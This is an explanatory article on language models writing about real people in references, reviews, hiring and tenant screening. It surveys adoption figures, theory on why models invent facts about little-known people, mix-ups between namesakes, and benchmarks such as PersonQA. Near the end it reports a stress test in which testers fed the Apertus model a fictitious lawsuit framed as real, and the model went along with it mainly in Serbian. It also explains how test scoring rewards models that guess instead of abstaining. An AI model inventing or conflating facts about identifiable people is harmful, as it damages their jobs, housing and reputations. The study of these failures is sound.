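# Language models as judges of reputation: harms to the people they describe

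## Where language models write about people's character, record and work

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write a good deal of text about real people. A manager might use one to draft an employee's annual review, and a recruiter with two hundred applications might ask for a paragraph on each. Readers may never have met the person described, and may treat them well or badly because of what the text says.

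A reputational judgment is a text that states facts about an identifiable person, or evaluates that person, and that others may use in deciding how to treat them. It need not be public or hostile, so a lukewarm confidential reference counts. The subject is the person it describes, who is usually neither its author nor its reader. Someone who gets a bad recipe from a chatbot can find out by cooking it, but the subject of a bad reference may only find out that someone else got the job.

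Such texts go wrong in three ways. A fabrication, usually called a hallucination in AI, is a false statement of fact that no source supports, such as a claim that a nurse once lost her licence when no record suggests it. A mix-up attaches a true fact about one person to another, often someone with the same name. The third failure is in evaluative wording, the part of a text that praises, ranks or characterises the subject rather than stating facts. If the same work history yields "brilliant" under one name and "pleasant" under another, the wording has shifted for a reason unrelated to the work. A careful reader with access to the records can catch a fabrication or a mix-up, but nobody can catch shifted wording from a single text, because "pleasant" is not false. Detecting it requires a paired-name test, an experiment that gives a model identical material and changes only the name.

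A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word (strictly the next token, which is a word or a piece of one). Its developer trains it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, by having it guess the next word and adjusting its internal numbers after each guess. This leaves statistical patterns in the model, not a separate file on each person. When a user asks about a name, the model computes which words are likely to follow, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It can draw on patterns from training and on any documents that the user or the surrounding software supplies with the question, such as a CV, a court record or a page of search results. Supplied documents generally help because the model can copy facts from them. But the finished sentence doesn't show whether a fact came from the documents or from training. If neither contains the fact,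 the model can produce a fluent guess, and this happens most often with people about whom the training text held little. Models can also decline to answer for lack of knowledge, which researchers call abstention.

Older scoring software takes fixed fields, such as late payments or years of experience, and returns a number or a rank. It can weigh a fact unfairly or attach the wrong person's record, but unlike a language model, it cannot make up a former employer. Surveys of "AI" in hiring or housing often count both kinds of software together, which limits what most of the adoption figures below can show.

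### References and staff reviews

A referee who uses a language model to write a letter of reference often gives it little material, such as a name, a role, a few remembered strengths and perhaps the subject's CV. The model turns these notes into a page of prose, which the referee edits and signs and an admissions officer or employer reads. The subject often never sees the letter, and applicants to US colleges routinely waive their legal right to do so. The referee is then the only person who could spot an invented achievement, but may not check carefully, having used the model to save effort.

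US high-school teachers are the best-documented case. *31% of Teachers Used ChatGPT for College Rec Letters* (Thacker, 2026) reports an early 2024 survey of 425 of them by the education research organisation foundry10. It found that 31% had used a generative AI tool to help write a college recommendation letter, most commonly to reduce stress. One teacher in Government Technology's *A Teacher's Use Case for AI* described using AI to start a template. The survey's sponsor had no product to sell, which makes the result more credible, but the figure is old for this field and today's share is probably higher. The survey covered only teachers, so it doesn't show how often employers use AI to write references.

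For a staff review, the manager supplies more material, including notes from the year, targets and colleagues' comments. The model drafts the narrative, or a plan for an employee who is falling short. The employee, the personnel department and whoever sets pay normally read the finished review, so the employee has at least a chance to object. Bloomberg Law reported in *JPMorgan and Others Let AI Into Performance Reviews, Cautiously* (2025) that JPMorgan Chase lets its managers use AI to help write these reviews, and that many managers elsewhere do so whether or not their employer approves. Dellarocas (2026), in *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews*, also assumed that many managers polish their reviews with AI.

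It is harder to establish how many managers use language models to assess their staff. The most widely circulated figure comes from Resume Builder, a company that sells résumé tools. Its *Half of Managers Use AI to Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* reports that about 65% of managers said they used AI at work, and that 91% of those used it to assess performance and 88% to draft improvement plans. Nearly six in ten of all the managers surveyed therefore used AI to assess performance. Going Concern's *ChatGPT Is Doing Performance Reviews and Deciding Layoffs Now* gives the sample as 1,342 Americans with direct reports. The tools were language models. Among the managers who used AI, 53% relied mainly on ChatGPT, and most of the rest on Microsoft's Copilot or Google's Gemini.

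The Resume Builder percentages are better evidence that the practice is common than of how common it is. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) pointed out that the data don't show what managers actually did, which could range from tidying notes to asking a chatbot whom to promote. The overall level of AI use also looks high beside independent polling. A year later, in August 2026, Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share of US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a week at 32%, and daily users at 16%. Both results could be right, since managers may well use AI more than their staff.

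### Background checks and searches on a name

A formal background check begins with criminal and court files and records of past jobs, qualifications and sometimes credit. A specialist company matches these records to the applicant and sells the result to an employer or landlord. In US law the result is typically a consumer report, which is a third party's report on a person used to decide on credit, work, housing or similar matters. A refusal based even partly on such a report is an adverse action, and the employer must then give the applicant a chance to see and dispute the information.

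Software increasingly processes records before a reader sees them. Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law. What Employers Must Know* (2026), by Daniel Cohen, a lawyer who represents consumers, describes platforms that combine employment history, education, online profiles and public records into match scores, flags, rankings or recommendations. A pending lawsuit against one of these platforms, Eightfold, which denies the allegations, will test whether such outputs are themselves consumer reports. Cohen argues that a clean output makes errors in the underlying records harder to notice, especially a "mixed file" that contains someone else's record. This is a mix-up in the sense above, and it is older than language models. A model that writes a confident paragraph from a mixed file may hide the existing error by leaving out details, such as a mismatched date of birth, that would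 have revealed it.

Cohen also states that more than 95% of US employers run checks before hiring. He gives no source, and the figure covers checks of every kind, so it indicates only how many people such software could reach.

Many checks on people involve no specialist. A recruiter, landlord or prospective business partner types a name into a search engine, and an AI summary, such as Google's AI Overviews, appears above the links. The model bases the summary on the pages the search retrieves for that name. When two people share the name, the results can include pages about both, and the model has to work out which facts belong to whom, often with little information to tell them apart. The searcher reads a few sentences and perhaps opens a link. The subject is not notified and may see a different summary when trying the same search, because the system can generate a new answer each time.

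### Job applicants

Applicant tracking systems, the databases through which most large employers handle applications, are decades old. Language models add the ability to interpret applications and write about the applicants. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes the general design. The system collects the applicant's documents and gives them to the model along with the job requirements and the employer's screening rules. The model then returns the form of judgment the employer has chosen, which may be a shortlist recommendation, a score, an assessment of each qualification, or a comparison with other applicants. A recruiter reviews some or all of the output. Roy and colleagues note that even when the recruiter makes the final decision, the system can influence which applications get attention and how candidates are characterised before a person looks at them.

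LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant is a product of this type. According to Brandon Hall Group's *LinkedIn’s Talent Solution*, it extracts the requirements from a job description, lets the recruiter adjust them, searches for candidates, evaluates their profiles and résumés, and writes an explanation of why each shortlisted person matches. The recruiter can use that explanation when discussing candidates with the hiring manager. LinkedIn says, in SHRM's *LinkedIn Debuts AI Agent to Streamline Recruiting Tasks*, that hirers stay "in the loop". But the explanations are for the employer's use, and an applicant who isn't shortlisted would ordinarily see neither the text nor the reasons.

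Some uses are less visible. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the technical literature, describes systems in which a language model adds detail to sparse résumés before another program compares them with job descriptions. The review warns that the model's plausible guesses can become false biographical evidence. It also describes a common arrangement in which the language model extracts or rewrites text and a smaller, faster model does the ranking. An applicant's score then comes from something like the old scoring software but may be based on facts supplied by a language model.

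Estimates of how common this is range from about a fifth to more than four fifths. The lower figures come mostly from professional bodies and academics. SHRM, the US professional body for human resources, surveyed its own research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% of organisations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among employers of 5,000 or more, the HR figure was 60%. The data are unweighted, and the report gives its sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. SHRM's *AI HR 2026 from hype to measured human centered impact* lists writing job advertisements and scheduling interviews as recruiting uses, along with screening résumés, so 27% is best read as an upper limit on AI screening in that sample. The figure also does not separate language models from older tools.

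The academic survey *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) asked 1,725 respondents separate questions about applicant tracking systems and AI tools such as ChatGPT. For HR purposes, 36.3% used AI tools weekly or daily and 26.2% never did. About 42% said that tracking systems handled screening frequently or always. However, "HR purposes" is broad and could mean only polishing a job advertisement.

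European surveys suggest that use of AI in recruitment and HR is patchy. In Britain, Hogarth and McCartney's *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* (2026) surveyed over 1,000 HR and people professionals for the CIPD, their professional body, with support from the recruitment firm Omni RMS. The summary in CIPD's *Resourcing and talent planning 2026* (2026) calls adoption of many recruitment technologies "fairly limited". In Germany, *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?* (2026) found that candidate screening was among the most common HR uses of AI, but over 20% of respondents worked in departments with no AI tools. Respondents reported little use of traditional machine learning, while language models were gaining ground. Use can grow quickly from a low base. *AI in recruitment*, a survey of UK charity recruiters by the job board CharityJob, found that the share who had ever used AI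 in recruitment rose from 16% in 2025 to 30% in 2026, though it covers only one sector.

Vendors' surveys give more dramatic results. Two of them come from MyPerfectResume and Resume Genius, which sell résumé software and profit when job seekers worry about machines reading their résumés. MyPerfectResume polled 1,000 US hiring managers and reported that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions (O'Bannon, 2026, *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*). In the same poll, 65% of managers said that AI now rejects applicants automatically before anyone reviews them (Workplace Journal, 2026, *AI now plays decisive role in hiring process, study finds*). Resume Genius found a similar headline number that year, about eight in ten hiring managers, but only 6% said that AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review, and 19% said that it screened some out under rules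 set by people (CPA Practice Advisor, *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*). Because the two surveys asked about such similar matters, the gap between 65% and 6% probably owes more to the wording of the questions than to any difference between employers.

A third vendor's survey suggests that the high figures may count any use of AI in hiring, while the low ones count only screening. The British job board CV-Library asked nearly 500 recruiters, and 83% said they used AI to make hiring faster or more efficient, but only 21% used it specifically to screen CVs, according to Onrec's *AI CV screening risks keeping women out of the workplace* (2026). Given this and SHRM's 27%, a reasonable guess is that about a fifth to a quarter of employers in the US and UK use AI for screening, though the share using language models is unknown. The share of applicants screened by AI is probably higher,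 because large employers receive more applications and are more likely to use it.

### Tenants

Landlords ask most of the questions that employers ask, and also ask about rent. *Tenant Application Screening*, from the surveyors' professional body RICS, describes tools that take in credit scores, rental history and criminal background, check stated income and employment against online databases, and search public records and feedback. The tools usually give the landlord or letting agent an indication of risk, such as the likelihood of late payment or damage, rather than a simple yes or no. The prospective tenant typically learns the decision. In the United States, a tenant refused on the basis of a consumer report also receives a notice that a report played a part, but the notice doesn't include the report's text.

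Much of this is still scoring software, whether or not it is labelled AI, and the available figures reveal little about how widely language models are used for it. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) estimate that 56.5% of US workers in real estate, rental and leasing used generative AI for work in the second quarter of 2026, up from 42.2% a year earlier. The survey is independent and measures generative tools specifically, but it doesn't distinguish agents who use a chatbot to describe a kitchen from those who use one to describe an applicant.

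The industry's own surveys are less specific about the technology. BSM's *AI on the Rise* reports that the share of property managers using any kind of AI tool rose from 21% to 45% between late 2023 and mid-2025, according to a study by their professional institute and the software vendor AppFolio. EliseAI, which sells AI to apartment operators, surveyed 280 executives and found that 92% had implemented AI. In that survey, 60% used it to automate conversations with residents, which suggests that much of the reported use doesn't involve judging applicants. None of these sources gives a figure for tenant screening, so their figures should not be used as estimates of it.

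### Summaries of reviews

Doctors, teachers, holiday hosts and builders have been reviewed online for two decades, but many prospective patients and customers now see a summary first. In 2024 Yelp, a US review site whose listings run from dentists to plumbers, began showing short summaries that a language model writes from customers' reviews. The model condenses dozens or hundreds of reviews of uneven quality into a few lines about what people tend to praise or complain about. The summaries are public, so the people they describe can read them, which makes this the most open of the uses described here. But a summary is harder to answer than a review. A dentist can reply to one angry patient by name and date, whereas "some patients mention billing problems" has no single author and may be based on two reviews out of three hundred, or on a review meant for the practice next door.

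Counting how many business listings carry a model-written summary, and how many readers read only that summary, would be a better way to measure the reach of these summaries than surveying users. A platform decides once for all the businesses it covers, and the people described on those pages are included whether or not they agree.

### One applicant, from documents to decision

Suppose an applicant named Joanne Pratt wants a job as a primary-school teacher, and the school district uses a pipeline like the one in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). That study ran 801 applications through GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. For each applicant, the model received the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of recorded interview answers. It returned a prose summary, ratings from 1 to 5 for experience, professionalism and fit, and an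 overall recommendation ranging from "definitely do not hire" to "definitely hire". Pratt's district has added a reference letter and a web search to the pipeline.

First, Pratt's old head teacher gives a chatbot four lines of notes for her reference letter, and the draft credits Pratt with founding a reading scheme that she only helped to run. The head lets this fabrication through partly because it is flattering, but it can still hurt Pratt if an interviewer asks about the scheme and she has to say she didn't found it. The draft also calls her "warm and dependable". The same notes might have produced "outstanding" under a different name, and neither Pratt nor the head can tell whether they would have.

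Pratt's résumé has a two-year gap from when she was looking after her father. If the district's software fills out sparse résumés before comparing them, it may add a plausible job, such as supply teaching, which would put a second fabrication in her file. In the interview she says that she has never had trouble managing a class, but the speech-to-text program drops the word "never". The language model's summary accurately repeats the garbled sentence, so this error is not one of the three failures. The harm to Pratt is the same, though, and comparing the summary with the transcript would not reveal the error.

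Another Joanne Pratt, two states away, lost her teaching licence in 2019, and a local paper covered it. The web search summary mixes up the two women, although each fact in it is true of one of them.

The model now condenses all of this into one paragraph and a row of ratings. The paragraph mentions solid experience, difficulty with classroom management and "possible concerns about past conduct", and the ratings include a 2 for professionalism. Readers can no longer tell where the errors came from, because the summary uses the same even tone for the newspaper, the missing word and the head teacher's four lines. The model also adds evaluative wording again as it chooses how to characterise her overall, and it can see her name when it does so.

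A recruiter opens the list, sorted by recommendation, and reads the top twenty files with some care. Pratt is sixty-first, so the recruiter never reaches her file, and she gets a two-line rejection email. If the licence story had come from a background-check company, US law would entitle her to a notice and a chance to dispute it. But it came from a search that someone at the district ran, so she hears nothing about it and assumes she was rejected because of the gap in her résumé.

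## Theory: why models invent facts about little-known people

If screening software added a supply-teaching job to Joanne Pratt's résumé, it would be making a plausible guess, which is the kind of error that theory explains best. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a model would make such guesses even if every sentence it learned from were true. Their first example is Adam Kalai's own birthday. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the date three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong answers.

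### Judging statements and writing them

The argument concerns a base model, which has been trained on a large body of text but not yet turned into a chatbot. It starts with a task that is easier than writing: sorting true statements from false ones. The test mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of plausible falsehoods, picked at random. This test works with any language model, because a language model assigns a probability to every statement. A statement is classed as "valid" if its probability is above a cut-off, which Kalai and colleagues set at one divided by the number of plausible falsehoods, and as "invalid" otherwise.

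Mistakes on this test become mistakes in writing. If a falsehood lands above the cut-off, the model gives it a relatively high probability, and that is also the probability with which the model will write it. If a truth lands below the cut-off, the model has given it too little, and the missing probability has to go somewhere, mostly to falsehoods. The result is:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of plausible falsehoods) − δ

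The middle term is small for something like a birthday, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and those statements' share of the training text. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a gap could improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities up or down.

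A base model with no information about a person's birthday can only guess on the judging test, so it gets half the items wrong. Its error rate when writing is about twice its error rate when judging, so it will get nearly every such birthday wrong when it writes.

### Facts that appear once

To estimate how many facts are in that position, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's method for working out how much of a population a sample has missed. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays. 800 concern celebrities, whose dates recur, and 200 come from obituaries and appear once each. The singleton rate, the share of facts seen exactly once, is 20%. This share also estimates the chance that the next mention will concern somebody new, because a sample with many one-offs probably comes from a population with many more of them. If users' questions follow the same pattern as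 the text, about 20% will concern people whose birthday the model has never seen, and it will get 364 out of 365 of those wrong. The paper's rule of thumb is therefore that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should err on at least about 20% of them.

The exact theorem holds with 99% probability and subtracts corrections. For birthdays, these are 2/364, δ, and a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With perfect calibration (δ = 0), the 20% becomes 19.3% for ten billion examples and less than 8% for a million.

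Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. That version did not account for questions or for "I don't know" as an answer. They also described a calibrated program that memorises every fact in its training text, otherwise picks unseen statements at random, and errs at close to the singleton rate, so the lower bound cannot in general be much higher than that rate. The example also shows that a model need not get the once-seen facts wrong. Their number is used to estimate how many facts the model never saw.

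Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each word from the few before it. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of invention rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. That is half what the rule of thumb suggests, but the models also became less well calibrated, and the bound subtracts miscalibration. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples worsened calibration further and, in some runs, halved the rate of invention. These results support the mathematics well, though the models are much simpler than a commercial chatbot.

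The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has one correct answer and one way of stating it, and that questions come in the same proportions as in the text. Relaxing the first two assumptions would probably raise the error rate. The theorem also assumes that the facts follow no pattern, which is true of birthdays but less true of jobs. A name is evidence of age, sex and country, so guessing someone's occupation from their name can beat chance, but such a guess relies on stereotypes. The result applies only to base models. Other systems can avoid hallucinating entirely, for example by looking up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replying "I don't know".

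Models are most prone to inventing facts about private individuals because much of what has been written about them appears only once. Thousands of documents repeat the main facts of a head of state's career, while a nurse's public record might consist of a register entry, a paragraph in a local paper and eventually an obituary. A later article in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), names obituaries and town meeting notes as likely sources of one-off facts, and contrasts them with capital cities, which models rarely get wrong. Repetition doesn't always prevent errors, however. The article points out that references to books and papers usually appear in several places, yet models have often invented them, perhaps because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The singleton rate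 is therefore a lower bound on the error rate, which can be much higher.

### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Developers train base models further, partly to stop them from inventing facts, and this helps. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining invention to how the field scores its tests. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore scores 1/365 of a point on average, which is still more than "I don't know" scores. Of ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they tend to choose versions that guess.

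"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question itself. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. A model with a 95% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should decline. At exactly 90%, both choices have an expected score of 0.

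The Nature article reports a test of four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions, with stated penalties for wrong answers. The models declined to answer more often as the penalties rose, but not nearly often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

The mathematics is simple and clearly right. Under the usual marking, guessing earns a higher expected score than declining to answer. It is less clear how much of today's invention this marking causes, and finding out would require training otherwise identical models under both schemes. It also matters who chooses the threshold t. A recruiter in a hurry might accept 0.5, but a wrong answer harms the applicant, who has no say in the choice. The article acknowledges that real users rarely state a threshold.

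### Familiar names and missing facts

A model can follow such a rule only if something inside it tracks whether it has the facts. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in small open models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into components that often correspond to recognisable things. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts right about it, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some components responded almost exclusively to known names and others to unknown ones, whether the name belonged to a player or a song.

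The researchers then changed the components directly. When they turned up the "unknown" component in the smallest model, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and even one about a famous player. The model normally declined to answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when they turned up the "known" component. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation would be, though the effects were weaker in the larger models.

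Anthropic's researchers found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they described in 2025 in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. Components that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default, and components for familiar names suppress them. The name "Michael Jordan" activates the familiar-name components, and the model answers "basketball". The unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin" leaves the default in place, and the model apologises. The model can invent an answer when a name is only partly familiar. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that Karpathy had no part in writing. His name had weakly activated the familiar-name components, although the model evidently had no reliable title to go with it. Suppressing those components eventually made the model decline, as it had done from the start for a less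 well-known researcher, Josh Batson. The researchers acknowledge that this is only part of the mechanism. They had to change the components' activity much more than it changes in normal use, and activating the "unknown name" components did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan.

If this holds generally, the people most at risk are different for base models and chatbots. A base model is most likely to invent facts about people its training text never mentions. A chatbot that has learned to decline on unfamiliar names gives those people some protection, so the most exposed are people whose names are only partly familiar to it, such as a local councillor, a mid-career academic, or a private person with a better-known namesake.

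Models can also distinguish famous names from others well before they can reliably give facts about the people. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) gave four versions of the Polish model Bielik the names of 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. Even in the smallest version, internal activity separated the famous names almost perfectly from both the obscure and the invented ones. But from smallest to largest, the models were consistently correct about only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes. When the marking forgave answers that were merely cut short, the counts rose to 6, 16, 24 and 33. The models declined to answer only twice in 2,520 responses, a third of which were about invented athletes. These models are small, but they show that a clear internal signal does not help the person described unless training has connected it to whether the model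 answers.

### How accurate sources produce a mix-up

In the models that Ferrando and colleagues examined, early layers gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later layers retrieve facts from that position. Only the surrounding words, such as a town or an employer, would therefore let a model distinguish two women called Joanne Pratt. If the training text contained much more about one of them, the model will probably state facts about her even when the user meant the other.

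A model may confuse two similar people even when it is given a fact that rules one of them out. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, generated descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models to choose. In their example, the model must decide whether a physicist who did not formulate special relativity is Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi. It may still pick Einstein, because its training text associates him so strongly with relativity. Over 2,925 questions, with web search turned off, eight model set-ups from four leading developers chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37% of the time. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when the researchers asked about the relevant facts separately, so it had the knowledge but failed to apply it.

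Hu and colleagues attribute this to frequency. In their mathematical account, the odds of the wrong answer grow with how much more often its association appeared in training than the right one's. The derivation makes the strong assumption that the question doesn't change the relative odds of the two candidates, and the error rates alone don't establish the cause. They accept that a model may learn to tell two people apart if they often appeared together in its training data. That could help with Einstein and Fermi, but a schoolteacher and her namesake in another state have probably never appeared in the same article.

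Retrieval, which means searching for documents and giving them to the model with the question, reduces fabrication but does less to prevent mix-ups. As in the web search on Pratt, the model can accurately copy a reliable source about the wrong woman. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this "entity conflation". A confidence threshold doesn't help much either, because the model may be 95% sure that Joanne Pratt lost her licence and be right about a different Joanne Pratt. Kalai and colleagues' definition of an error excludes such cases because it doesn't cover unstated context, such as which person the user meant.

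A model's answers can also reflect what it learned in training rather than the retrieved documents. *Entity recognition as a selective modulator*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an exploratory test of Llama 3.1 using the name Mary Mallon, the cook known as "Typhoid Mary", whom New York's authorities quarantined. When the question included her name, the model ranked isolation first among public health measures, regardless of the lab results. One notorious name in one model is weak evidence, but the test is worth repeating because a similar effect could harm people who share a name with a convicted fraudster.

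OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper for general readers, notes that some questions cannot be answered however good the search is. What Pratt did in her two undocumented years is probably one of them. Under ordinary marking, a model still scores better on average by guessing than by saying it does not know.

### Damage and demand

In the theory, a wrong birthday counts the same as an invented conviction, and a biography with one falsehood counts the same as a biography with ten. The theory also doesn't predict which falsehood a model will produce. It gives a reason to expect guesses about a stranger's past, but not accusations in particular. Accusations presumably depend on the question, since asking about someone's "criminal record" is more likely to produce a damaging guess than asking about their career.

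The theory also doesn't account for how often users ask about each person. The 20% in the birthday example is a share of questions, calculated as if users asked about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, which real users don't do. Strangers seldom ask a chatbot about a primary-school teacher until she applies for a job or a flat, and then several may ask in the same week while deciding whether to hire her or rent to her.

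## Benchmark tests: how often models say false things about named people

The theory puts a lower limit on the errors of an idealised model. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to measure how often real models say false things about real people. OpenAI's PersonQA benchmark drew news coverage in April 2025, when two of the company's new models gave more wrong answers on it than an older one.

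### PersonQA

OpenAI (2025) published those scores in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the kind of safety and testing report that a developer issues with a new model. In PersonQA, a model answers questions about people, and its answers are checked against publicly available facts. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and the "hallucination rate" is the share it answers incorrectly, whether through mix-ups or fabrications. The two figures don't add up to 100%, presumably because the model declined to answer some questions. The benchmark is internal to OpenAI. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, could find no further published details, so outsiders can only guess how many questions it has and how famous its people are.

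Accuracy and the hallucination rate each mean little without the other. Suppose two models get the same 100 questions about people. The first answers 48 correctly and 12 incorrectly, and says "I don't know" to the other 40. The second answers 95, with 60 right and 35 wrong. The second model has higher accuracy (60% compared with 48%), but it also makes almost three times as many false statements, and 37% of its answers are wrong, compared with 20% of the first model's. A low hallucination rate can also mislead, because a model that never answered would score zero, the best possible result.

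OpenAI's own models followed much the same pattern. On PersonQA, the older o1 answered 47% of questions correctly and 16% incorrectly, while o3 answered 59% correctly and 33% incorrectly. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, and said it needed more research to understand why. Out of every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1 did, which added more false claims about people (17) than true ones (12).

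PersonQA appeared again that August in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download and build into a product. This time, OpenAI ran the test without giving the models web access. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two.

| Model and date of card | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
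|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (April 2025) | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| o4-mini (August 2025) | 36% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 30% | 49% | 21% | 62% |
| gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) | 16% | 53% | 31% | 77% |

In the two rows for o4-mini, accuracy hardly changed between April and August, but the rate of wrong answers fell by a quarter. OpenAI may have tested a later version of the model or changed the set-up, so only scores from the same card are safe to compare. All the scores are too old to serve as estimates for today's leading models, but the pattern by size probably still matters. OpenAI expected the smaller models to do worse because they know less about the world, and a company that screens thousands of applicants has a financial reason to pick a small model.

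### What OpenAI has measured since

OpenAI was already using other tests for its main models by then. Its system card for GPT-5, also from August 2025, includes FActScore, which asks a model for biographies of notable people. The grader, o3, listed the factual claims in each biography and checked them on the web in batches of ten. Across this and two similar tests, GPT-5's reasoning version made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without web access. People agreed with a comparable grader's verdicts on ordinary ChatGPT conversations only 75% of the time, but o3's grading errors would have to favor GPT-5 heavily to produce a fivefold difference.

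FActScore counts errors per claim, which can make a biography seem safer than it is. If 2% of claims are wrong and each biography makes 30 claims, about 45% of biographies will contain at least one error, assuming errors occur independently.

More recent system cards test models on ChatGPT conversations in which a user had flagged a factual mistake. Zvi's *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on that model's card, describes one such test, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports another. OpenAI measures how often the new model makes any error in such a conversation and how often it repeats the one the user flagged. Astra did substantially better on both measures than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually error-prone, so the error rates are higher than what users normally see.

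For reputational judgments, the selection of conversations is a bigger problem than the inflated rates. Users can flag only the errors they notice. Someone who asks about their own employer may spot a mistake at once, but a landlord who asks about a stranger has nothing to check the answer against. A test built from flagged errors will therefore tend to miss the false statements most likely to do harm. OpenAI also doesn't report results for people separately from other subjects.

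The published hallucination rates changed twice in two days. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the September launch announcement. The first gave rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. Later that day they were 2% and 9.4%, and by the following evening the original figures had returned. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, which is a lot for a rate of 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that the system card gives "barely any details" about the test and omits even the number of items. Astra had the lower rate in every version, and that ranking is probably right. The exact rate deserves little weight, especially since OpenAI reports each model's best score across reasoning settings, while many users get a faster one.

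### An invented lawsuit in five languages

Apertus, a family of free-to-download models built by Swiss public institutions, has been tested more directly. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes manual checks for "private person defamation" that the team ran before releasing version 1.5 in October 2026. The team had in mind a user who looks up a real person and gets information that is partly wrong and prejudicial.

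In one check, the testers used a two-stage prompt that treated a fictitious lawsuit as real, to see whether the model would go along with it. The report doesn't give the wording, but a user who has heard a rumour might do something similar by asking how the case against a neighbour ended. In the other check, they looked for biographies that were correct enough to identify a particular private person but wrong about that person's life. These are worth looking for because a correct town and employer attach the false parts to someone real, while a wholly invented biography may point to nobody.

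The testers ran every check in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian in Cyrillic script. They chose Serbian because many people in Switzerland speak it and it is a "low-resource" language, meaning one with relatively little training text. Results varied widely between languages and between names. In the vast majority of cases, the model refused to write about the person. When it did write something, it added disclaimers or produced a text that a reader couldn't reasonably connect with a real person. It also rejected the invented lawsuit almost every time, except in Serbian.

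Xu and colleagues accepted that this could be better, but judged the model an improvement on other commonly used open models and decided not to block the release. That standard is defensible for a free model, since users who couldn't get Apertus would presumably use one of the others, but it offers less reassurance to a person whose neighbours ask about them in Serbian. Outsiders also can't easily assess the decision, because the report omits how many names the testers tried, how often the model accepted the lawsuit in Serbian, and how the rival models scored.

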